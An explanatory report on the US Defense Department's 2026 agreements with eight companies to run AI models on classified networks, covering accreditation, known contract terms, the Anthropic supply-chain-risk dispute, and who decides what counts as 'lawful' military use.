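# Agreements to run commercial AI models on the US military's classified networks for lawful purposes

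## Background: the networks, the companies and how the agreements came about

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks, the closed computer systems the military uses for secret information. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle. The Department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and issued the announcement under that name. It wrote that the companies would deploy their AI "for lawful operational use" and that the effort would serve warfighting, intelligence and the Department's everyday operations.

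The word "lawful" was at the center of a dispute between the Department and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had been the first AI company on the Department's classified systems, and its terms prohibited two uses even where the law allowed them: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The Department wanted a lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, with no exceptions set by the supplier. Anthropic refused. The Department then declared the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products on security grounds, and turned to Anthropic's competitors.

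Observers interpreted the phrase about lawful use in the May announcement differently. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* presents it as the standard over which Anthropic and the Department had fallen out. In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, thought the Department was wise to emphasise lawful use, given public anxiety about the technology. Her reading fits the words, but the history favours the first one. Anthropic and the Department had disagreed about whether a supplier could add limits beyond those in law, though neither had asked for a right to break the law.

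The announcement is a press release with few details. The Department did not say when the models would arrive or give prices, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A spokesperson told the outlet that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The first version of the announcement listed seven companies, and Oracle was added a few hours later. Public knowledge of the contract terms comes mostly from company statements, press reports and government records on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept sued to get those records, and Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) covers them.

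The eight companies supply different things. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which took over xAI, the maker of the Grok models, earlier in 2026) develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. NVIDIA and Reflection, a young firm that NVIDIA backs, work on open-weight models, whose files the developer releases so that users can run and alter them without the developer. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle matter here mainly for their data centres. Emil Michael, the under secretary who serves as the Department's technology chief, drew a similar distinction on CNBC that day. He said he had wanted open-source suppliers, proprietary ones and "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS", according to Breaking Defense. The Department calls all eight "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies", which suggests a wider choice of models than there is.

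### Classified networks and impact levels

The US government classifies information as Secret if its disclosure would cause "serious damage" to national security, and as Top Secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage". It keeps the two levels on separate networks. SIPRNet, the Department's main network for Secret material, and JWICS, the Top Secret counterpart, have no open connection to the public internet. People who work on these networks call them "the high side".

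ChatGPT users send their questions over the internet to servers that OpenAI controls. SIPRNet users can't reach those servers because their network is separated from the internet, so a copy of the model has to run on computers inside the secure environment.

The Department rates cloud computing, meaning the computing power and software it rents, on a scale of impact levels (IL). An office may put data only on a cloud service authorised for that data's level or a higher one. The first four rows below follow two official documents. *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* is a set of slides from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Department's network infrastructure. *DoD Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) is the Department of Defense's security guide for cloud companies. The last row relies on press accounts.

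| Level | What it holds |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Information fit for public release, and some other unclassified material of low sensitivity |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information: not secret, but with limits on who may see it |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information, plus unclassified national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| IL7 | The most highly classified systems, including Top Secret |

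The Department merged Levels 1 and 3 into their neighbours, and the official scale now stops at IL6. An earlier edition of the guide had a section on cloud services for information above Secret, but the Department removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*, a log of the changes. People in the field kept using the term IL7 anyway, which is presumably why Breaking Defense called it "semi-official". The May announcement covers both IL6 and IL7. An outsider can look up much of what a supplier must do to reach IL6, but the guide has no entry for IL7.

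### How a model gets onto a classified network

A supplier needs clearance for its people and accreditation for its product. The clearance rules are the same as for any defence contractor. A company that will hold classified material needs a facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which checks, among other things, whether foreign owners could influence the firm. Staff who will work on the system need personal clearances that match the classification of its data. This limits how many of a developer's engineers can work on a classified deployment, even at a large company.

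Accreditation concerns the technology, and for a cloud service the central step is a provisional authorisation from DISA. The service starts from the "High" baseline of FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for vetting cloud services. The Department adds its own controls and, at IL6, a further set for classified systems, as Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* sets out. The office that wants to use the service must then assess and authorise its own system, though AWS describes DISA's authorisation as a reusable certification that shortens this work.

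According to the DISA slides, provisional authorisations go to particular cloud services, not to the companies that provide them. A firm with one product on the Secret network therefore has no automatic right to add another, and a signed agreement is not an authorisation. In covering the May announcement, Breaking Defense reported that the eight companies' AI was "now approved" for IL6 and IL7, while DefenseScoop found it unclear whether all eight had full authorisation or whether some were on a fast track towards it. DefenseScoop's more cautious account is the better one, because the Department itself used the future tense, writing that the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at both levels.

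Models have reached classified networks by two main routes. One is through a government cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud company sets apart for official customers. IL6 requires physical separation, with dedicated infrastructure at every site, according to the security firm Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*. A supplier may build this infrastructure itself or place its service inside another company's authorised cloud. The second option suits a model developer with no classified data centres of its own, which partly explains why cloud companies and model developers appear on the same list.

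The other route is to put the model inside a product that the military already uses. Claude got onto the classified networks this way, through a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and sensor data for commanders and analysts, including for finding targets. Users work in Palantir's software while the language model runs in the background. The Department favoured this approach well before the dispute. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) described embedding AI models in Maven and other data platforms so that staff could use them where the data already was.

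An embedded model makes it harder to tell who agreed to what, because the developer has terms with the contractor and the contractor has terms with the Department. The developer may also have a direct agreement with the Department, as Anthropic did from July 2025.

### GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform

GenAI.mil, a website where the Department's staff can use commercial chatbots at work, is separate from the classified agreements, though news coverage often conflates them. It operates at IL5, so it can take sensitive documents but not secret ones. The Department launched it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was also due to join, but the dispute prevented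 it.

Most of the large usage figures are for the GenAI.mil platform, including the 1.3 million users the Department cited in its May announcement about classified networks. By September, the platform had drawn more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Nobody has published comparable numbers for the classified networks.

User counts are also little guide to what people can do there. The Department wrote in May that its personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents", meaning AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. In September, an official with access to GenAI.mil complained that they could not build agents on it or connect it to an email inbox, and that they got far more done at home with a paid Claude subscription (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic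 by October*). This is one anonymous person's experience, and the official and the Department may mean different things by "agent", but it is a reason to treat the Department's count with some care.

GenAI.mil also gives an idea of how long it can take to get from an announcement to a working system. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that its chatbot was joining the platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). Staff could not log in to it until almost seven months later, even though the system was unclassified.

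GenAI.mil may not stay separate from the classified deployments. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Department's AI office, told Federal News Network that the Department wanted to extend GenAI.mil to IL6 and IL7 with more models. For now, statements about GenAI.mil are not evidence of what runs on the Secret or Top Secret networks.

### From the first use of Claude to December 2026

The main events ran as follows.

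- 2024: The Department began using Claude in connection with military operations, according to a court order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces.
- 14 July 2025: The Department awarded prototype agreements, contracts to build and test trial versions of a technology, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million.
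- 9 January 2026: Pete Hegseth, the Secretary, issued an AI strategy that included an order to write "any lawful use" language into the Department's AI contracts.
- 24 to 27 February: Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the 24th and gave the company until the 27th to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on the 26th, by the appeals court's account as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).
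- 27 February to 6 March: President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth made a formal supply chain risk determination on 3 March, and three days later the Department's chief information officer ordered the products' removal within 180 days.
- 28 February: OpenAI announced an agreement of its own for classified networks.
- April: Google reached one too.
- 1 May: The Department announced its agreements with the eight companies.
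- 27 August: A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic. The judge found the designation "illegal and baseless", as reported by Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.
- 25 September: The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Department in a separate challenge.

The two rulings can both stand because the Department had acted under two different laws, and only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under one of them. On 13 October, Anthropic asked that court's full bench to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when the legal analyst Samuel Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. By early December, no settlement had become public, and no ninth company had publicly joined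 the list.

Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, a few weeks after the 180 days ran out. He also gave the clearest public indication of which new models are in use. He said people working in Maven had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them better than Claude, and had found Grok faster than either. If he is right, OpenAI's and SpaceX's models are now in a system that the military uses for operations, though he has an interest in the switch going well. Vincent reported nothing as specific about the other six companies.

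## What the agreements say, company by company

### Prototype agreements as a legal form

The Department buys most goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which has standard clauses on pricing, audits, disputes and termination. Its 2025 prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI fall outside the FAR. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal procurement record for OpenAI's award, lists it as an "other transaction agreement" of the prototype type. An other transaction binds both sides but is not legally a procurement contract, so the parties negotiate most of the terms themselves. Congress gave the Department this option partly to attract technology firms that avoid government work because of the usual rules.

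The 2025 deals almost certainly rest on section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code, which lets the Department make prototype agreements of this type, though the procurement record does not cite a statute. Section 4022 requires a company from outside the traditional defence industry to play a significant part in the project, unless the parties meet an alternative condition such as sharing the cost. The record's entry for OpenAI on this requirement is "Non-Traditional Significant Participation". The section also lets the Department follow a successful prototype with a production deal without a new competition, if the prototype agreement was itself competed. The record lists OpenAI's award as competed, so a small trial contract could lead to a much larger one.

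The contracts were still small in early 2026. At the end of March, the record showed about $2 million committed to OpenAI, against the $200 million ceiling. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the company received more from a separate $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Poulson also notes that other transactions do not appear on USASpending.gov, the public federal spending website, which helps explain why outsiders knew so little about the 2025 deals until The Intercept sued for the paperwork.

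For OpenAI and Google, at least, the classified deals are changes to these existing agreements. Modifications to a government contract add or replace its terms. OpenAI received its original award in June 2025, a month before the other three companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. On 6 February 2026 it signed a document accepting an expanded version, numbered P00003. On 27 February it signed the version that covers classified networks, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A Google spokesperson described the company's April deal as an amendment to its existing contract.

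A modification can be agreed quickly. The blogger thezvi reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI started negotiating the classified deal on a Wednesday and signed it that Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

OpenAI's post *Our agreement with the Department of War* (published 28 February 2026, updated 2 March) says the company could end the agreement if the government broke its terms, as "with any contract". But under the FAR's standard disputes clause, a contractor normally has to keep working until the dispute is resolved. In an "other transaction" agreement, the right to terminate depends on what the two sides wrote, and OpenAI's termination clause is not public. Termination would also cut off every user, even if only one office had broken the terms. And OpenAI would first have to find out about the breach, on a network that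 most of its staff can't access.

### The documents The Intercept obtained

The Intercept obtained the 2025 agreements with the four companies and later amendments, more than 400 pages in all. It got them under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government heavily redacted many of the pages. Biddle gives the fullest account of the unredacted text.

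The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. Much of the remaining text is about sharing knowledge. The Department may give the companies benchmark datasets (test problems drawn from military work) and brief them on its missions, threats and plans for AI. The companies brief the Department on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its AI strategy. Google also agreed to report on how US adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through and act out a simulated crisis.

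The companies must also give the Department "risk forecasting", meaning predictions of the dangers their next models might bring. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that this was a conflict of interest, since the companies would be judging their own products. She wants independent assessors to do the work. Her objection is strongest if the Department relies on the forecasts alone, but the Department should still ask for them, because developers know things about unreleased models that no outsider could.

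All four agreements mention refining models "in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies data and military conflict at the University of Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced, since both had already signed contracts to help build autonomous systems for the military. The phrase doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because an autonomous system may be a supply drone or a program that patches software, and Anthropic objected to weapons that kill without human involvement. The wording does show that the companies had agreed to work close to that line well before the dispute.

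As the work went on, the Department added items to its purchases. The government withheld the descriptions of these items, citing military secrecy and the companies' commercial confidentiality.

Only one of the released contracts, OpenAI's of 27 February, covers a classified deployment. It provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The government completely blacked out a section headed "System Oversight". Biddle found no such section in the released papers for Google and xAI, but those companies may have oversight terms in their classified-network agreements, which The Intercept was still waiting for in September.

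There is also some doubt about which papers are final. A government lawyer at first confirmed that a version calling for models with "minimal refusal rates" was the signed contract, but the Department and OpenAI say it was a draft released by mistake.

### Anthropic's earlier terms

Anthropic's usage terms are better documented than its competitors' because its lawsuit put them before a judge. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes them among the undisputed facts. The usage policy for defence users was less restrictive than the commercial one. It allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do certain kinds of intelligence collection, but it always contained the two prohibitions that the Department later objected to.

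The court said the Department's "platform partners", the firms through which the military got Claude, had accepted this policy. Michael, the Department's technology chief, referred in a March memo to Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". So at least for that route, the limits on military use were in an agreement between two companies. Anthropic also had its own prototype agreement with the Department, but Biddle mentions no usage limits in it when describing the released paperwork.

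The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see directly how the Department used the model. Early commentary by thezvi said Anthropic had engineers who could monitor users' queries, but the court's account deserves more trust because the court had sworn evidence that the government did not rebut.

The Department first demanded a lawful-use clause in the autumn of 2025, during talks with Anthropic about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the same two. From 4 December to 4 March, Michael and Amodei argued over them by email and exchanged draft wording. They never agreed on a text, so the terms above come from the old arrangement.

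### OpenAI's published clauses

OpenAI has published more contract wording than any other supplier, but only a few paragraphs. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, the company sent links to Altman's earlier public statements. Coverage of the 27 February document does not establish whether it contains the published clauses word for word, so the evidence for them is still OpenAI's own account.

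The main clause of OpenAI's agreement lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. More specific sentences on weapons and surveillance follow, which OpenAI says protect three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social-credit scoring. Unlike the red lines, the contract clauses have exceptions.

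On weapons, the contract prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of those requires human control, the prohibition does not apply. The rule on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval under the same authorities. The February clause on surveillance prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the surveillance laws and directives in the contract's preceding sentence. An OpenAI spokesperson told Biddle in September that the company's restrictions were "reflected in our signed agreement". The clauses reflect those restrictions in the sense that they deal with the same subjects.

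Critics objected within days that the February text did not cover information the government can buy. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it mentioned only "private information", which would not have stopped the use of personal data from brokers. On 2 March, OpenAI announced extra wording that bars the Department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons or nationals, and extends the ban to commercially acquired personal data. The new wording is stricter, though how much it prohibits depends on the legal meaning of "surveillance".

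OpenAI also wrote in March that the Department had "affirmed" that its own intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services. The clauses OpenAI published do not include this promise. The company's accounts also differ on what reversing it would take. OpenAI's post requires "a new agreement", while Altman wrote of "a follow-on modification", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI got onto the classified networks in three days through a modification. If Altman's version is right, the promise protects against an NSA office quietly adopting the tool, but OpenAI and the Department could still agree to change the terms later.

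OpenAI says its technical arrangements matter more than the contract's clauses. It says it "retains full discretion" over its safety stack (the safeguards around the model) and supplies the model only through the cloud, with cleared staff "in the loop". None of this is in the published contract wording. The released document supports the claim about staff in part, since OpenAI engineers will work alongside the military, but Biddle describes their job as helping government employees install and use the system. The blacked-out oversight section may give the company's safety researchers a checking role, but outsiders can't tell.

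### Google's reported contract

The Information, a technology news site, reported Google's terms based on one person familiar with the deal, and most other outlets repeated its report. Reuters, whose version ran in The Jerusalem Post, could not verify it. Soon afterwards, an official in Michael's office told the Washington Examiner that the agreement contains "lawful use" language (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026), and a source told Axios the same. Neither confirmed the rest of the wording.

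By this account, the Department may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, which includes choosing their targets. The sentence ends with a qualifier, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

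The sentence about the limit is ambiguous, which the coverage mostly overlooked. The words about human oversight come after both surveillance and weapons. If they apply only to weapons, the parties agree that domestic mass surveillance should not happen at all. If they apply to both, mass surveillance with a human supervisor would be acceptable. Google's public statement has the same ambiguity, since it opposes the use of AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight".

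Google's contract differs more sharply from OpenAI's on safeguards. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* calls Google's the more permissive of the two, because OpenAI claims full control over its safety mechanisms while Google agreed to change its own on request. This comparison is provisional because it relies on OpenAI's description of its own deal and an anonymous account of Google's. Google told the Washington Examiner that it was providing access to its commercial models "with industry-standard practices and terms", which does not contradict the comparison but could describe almost any contract.

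The reported wording of Google's deal includes a sentence on surveillance and weapons, though Google doesn't seem to have a way to enforce it. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* isn't quite right to describe the deal as having no carve-outs for either.

### SpaceX and the other five companies

Nobody has published the contract wording of the classified deal for SpaceX's xAI models. The Next Web describes xAI as having signed "without apparent restrictions", which may mean only that no restrictions had come to light. The evidence from the unclassified side is slightly better. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported, in connection with GenAI.mil, that xAI and Google had accepted the "all lawful use" clause and removed some restrictions built into their models. OpenAI also accepted the clause, but supplied the same ChatGPT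 that the public uses, with its normal safeguards. xAI may well have taken the same approach on the classified networks as it did on GenAI.mil, but no source confirms this.

The Department's phrase "for lawful operational use" is the only public information about which uses the agreements with NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle permit or prohibit. When reporters asked, Amazon replied that it had supported the military for more than a decade, Microsoft declined to comment, and NVIDIA, Reflection and Oracle had not answered by the time Redmondmag (2026) published its account. The legal form of these five deals is also unknown. None of the companies was among the four that received prototype agreements in 2025, so their terms may be in new agreements or in changes to older contracts.

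Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in the Department's AI contracts, so all eight agreements probably contain some version of it. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* says the seven companies besides OpenAI "presumably" accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI, which did ask the Department to offer its terms to everyone. But Google's reported wording differs from OpenAI's, and Google is the only other company whose terms have leaked. It is not known whether any of the five companies negotiated an extra sentence on surveillance or weapons.

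The question also matters less for Microsoft, AWS and Oracle, which mainly supply data centres. In that role they have no models of their own to train or filter, though they could still write limits on use into their contracts.

### The known terms side by side

The Anthropic row lists the terms in force before the dispute. "Not public" means no released document, company statement or credible press report states the term.

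| Company | Permitted purpose | Surveillance limit | Weapons limit | Control of safeguards | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (earlier terms) | Uses allowed by its defence usage policy, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic trains the model but cannot change it after delivery | Court order, US District Court for the Northern District of California |
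| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, consistent with applicable laws | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI claims full discretion; the oversight section is redacted | Company statement, OpenAI; released document, Biddle |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance; the oversight exception may apply | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google helps to adjust settings at the government's request | Press report from one anonymous source, The Jerusalem Post; an official confirmed only the lawful-use language, Washington Examiner |
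| SpaceX (xAI) | "All lawful use", reported for GenAI.mil; "lawful operational use" on classified networks | Not public | Not public | Removed some model restrictions for GenAI.mil; not public for classified networks | Press report, Semafor; Department announcement |
| NVIDIA | "Lawful operational use" | Not public | Not public | Not public | Department announcement |
| Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | Not public | Not public | Not public | Department announcement |
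| Microsoft | "Lawful operational use" | Not public | Not public | Not public | Department announcement |
| AWS | "Lawful operational use" | Not public | Not public | Not public | Department announcement |
| Oracle | "Lawful operational use" | Not public | Not public | Not public | Department announcement |

### Binding words and statements of intent

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, instead of laws and regulations. If she is right, the choice of verb in a contract can determine whether a rule exists. Lawyers generally use "shall not" or "will not" to create a duty, and a party that violates that duty breaches the contract. "Should not" usually expresses a recommendation, while "is not intended for" describes a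 product's intended use.

Suppose an office knowingly used a model for a kind of domestic surveillance that both contracts cover. Under OpenAI's March wording, that the system "shall not be intentionally used" this way, the Department would be in breach and OpenAI would have a ground for ending the deal. Under Google's reported wording, that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" such surveillance, Google would first have to establish that the sentence created a duty, and the no-veto clause would make that harder. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised Google's deal for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reported. He is largely right about the leaked wording, but Google could still cite the sentence in a complaint, and an unpublished clause elsewhere in the contract could give it more force.

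OpenAI's promise uses a stronger verb, but it too has a qualifier, the word "intentionally", so accidental surveillance would not break it. An example would be a model pulling in more data on Americans than the user wanted.

In the second sentence of the March wording, "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" the tracking and monitoring of US persons. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army quoted by thezvi, thought a government lawyer acting in bad faith could exploit this phrasing by arguing that "this limitation prohibits" is stronger, so the parties must have meant something weaker. He still thought the new language was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith. The wording also helps OpenAI because it puts the Department's own reading on record, which would make it awkward for the Department to argue the opposite later.

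The words around a firm verb can also weaken it. In the failed talks with Anthropic, the Department offered to promise that it would "monitor and retain the ability to override or disable the AI system", followed by "as appropriate". According to thezvi, Anthropic's lawyers saw that phrase as a loophole. The Department could decide that an off switch was not appropriate for a certain system, perhaps because an enemy might get hold of it, and go without one while still keeping its promise.

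Under OpenAI's weapons clause, the system "will not" direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The Department writes its own policy, but OpenAI says later changes would not loosen the contract because it refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stand today. In the published text, however, only the Department's directive on autonomous weapons is dated.

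## What "lawful" means and who decides

A supplier that signs a lawful-use clause agrees in advance to every legal use of its model and gives up any limit in its usage policy that is stricter than the law. The clause narrows what the supplier can object to, but it doesn't change what is legal, since statutes and the Constitution bind the Department regardless of its contracts. Anthropic could object to a legal use under its old terms, whereas a company whose contract has only a lawful-use clause must show that the use broke the law. The outcome then depends largely on what counts as law and who decides.

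In the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Hegseth ordered officials to "incorporate standard 'any lawful use' language" in AI contracts within 180 days, by 8 July. The memo does not define "lawful" or provide model wording, and the clauses that have become public differ from one another.

Hegseth also wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads this as applying to technology as well as contracts, meaning that the Department doesn't want a model that refuses a legal request because of its maker's safety policy. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* warns contractors of a conflict between this requirement and ordinary commercial safeguards, and raises the possibility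 of separate products for the military. Civilian agencies may adopt similar terms. According to Tillipman, a draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, would forbid AI systems to refuse work because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses that draft in the context of the Anthropic dispute.

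OpenAI's deal lets the Department use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI also claims full discretion over its safety stack. Tillipman asks which prevails if a filter blocks a legal request, and the published clauses don't settle this. Altman told employees he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". That hope rests on bargaining power, which suggests that the contract doesn't clearly protect the filters.

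### Three meanings of "lawful"

"Lawful" could refer to the law itself, meaning statutes, the Constitution and the treaties that bind the United States. A use is then lawful unless one of these prohibits it. The Department can't change this law alone. Congress can amend a statute, and a court can reject the Department's interpretation of it.

"Lawful" could also require compliance with the Department's own directives and orders on what its staff may do. These policies usually add limits to those in statute, so fewer uses would be lawful on this reading. But the Secretary can rewrite most of them without approval from outside the executive branch.

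"Lawful" could also mean that the government's lawyers have judged a use to be legal. Their answers can differ from a judge's where the law is unclear, even though both are supposed to apply the same law, and old statutes are often unclear about new technology. Someone other than a judge will almost always have to decide before the operation starts.

OpenAI's published sentence on weapons applies where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. If "lawful" already covered policy, the drafters would have had little reason to list policy separately. So "all lawful purposes" most naturally refers to the law itself, and an office that broke only a Department directive would face a disciplinary problem but might not breach the contract. This reading is uncertain because the same clause requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which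 could include some Department policy. The published text doesn't identify these protocols. Nobody has reported a similar phrase in Google's contract.

Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) distinguishes legal baselines, contract terms and the companies' own model policies, and argues that the main difficulty arises where these diverge. But it counts rules of engagement as part of the legal baseline, alongside domestic law and the law of war. Rules of engagement are orders that the military issues and can change. Grouping them with statutes obscures how much of "the law" the military can rewrite, which should be a supplier's main concern.

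### How the government decides, and when a court reviews it

Most requests to a model on a classified network will never reach a lawyer. Users will rely on their training and standing rules. Military operations get closer legal review. Judge advocates, the uniformed lawyers who serve with commands, advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement, including on proposed targets, but the commander makes the decision.

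Lawyers also review new weapons before the military fields them. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* describes the international version of this duty, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified that protocol, but the Department's policy requires a similar review. A chatbot that summarises intelligence or ranks targets may not get this review because, as Fudan University points out, the military may buy it without calling it a weapon.

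Harder questions go to the Department's general counsel, its chief legal officer, and a few go on to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The executive branch treats that office's opinions as binding, and many of them are secret. In a 2010 memo, the office concluded that the government could lawfully kill Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen in Yemen whom officials regarded as an al-Qaeda leader. A federal judge dismissed his father's lawsuit that December, and a drone strike killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. The memo became public in June 2014, after an appeals court ordered its release. If a model supplied under a lawful-use clause had helped plan that strike, its supplier would have had no way to learn the legal reasoning for almost three years afterwards.

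All these lawyers work for the officials they advise. Many give unwelcome advice anyway, but those officials can replace them. In February 2025, Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

Courts review few of these judgements. People who sue over a secret programme must first show that it affected them, which is difficult because the programme is secret. The government can withhold evidence as a state secret, and judges treat many decisions about the use of force as political questions that courts cannot decide. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused on that ground to hear claims by the owner of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant, which US missiles had destroyed in 1998. Review is more likely when the government needs a judge, for instance to approve certain surveillance or to admit evidence at a criminal trial.

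A supplier could in principle bring a contract dispute. Tillipman argues that this is no real check, because the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". The dispute would end months or years after the disputed use. The usual remedy under standard procurement rules is money, but those rules don't govern the prototype agreements.

The judges in the Anthropic litigation examined how the Department treated a supplier, not whether any particular use of Claude was legal, so the case has not settled what "lawful" means. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims but described the Department as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The Department can therefore keep insisting on the clause and buying from companies that accept it. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the company's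 exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Department secures AI "during an active military conflict". Judges this reluctant to interfere with a purchasing decision will probably be more reluctant to interfere with an operation.

### The Department's case for the clause

Officials have made their case in posts, memos and court filings. It runs roughly like this:

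1. The elected government, and no private company, should decide military policy.
2. Existing law already prohibits the abuses that Anthropic worries about.
3. A supplier that can forbid lawful uses puts operations at risk.

Suppliers should therefore agree to every lawful use.

Few people dispute that elected officials should decide military policy. Amodei wrote in February that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Khlaaf, the AI Now scientist who distrusts the Department's deals, told The Intercept she worried about corporations making decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". Michael says the military's rules can't be controlled by one company, as Toh and Mullins report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026).

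It is less clear that a limit on use takes such decisions away from the government. If a company won't sell its product for a certain purpose, the Department can still pursue that purpose with other tools, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Limits on use are also routine in commercial software licences. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) reports that federal agencies most commonly buy AI as an ordinary commercial product, on commercial terms.

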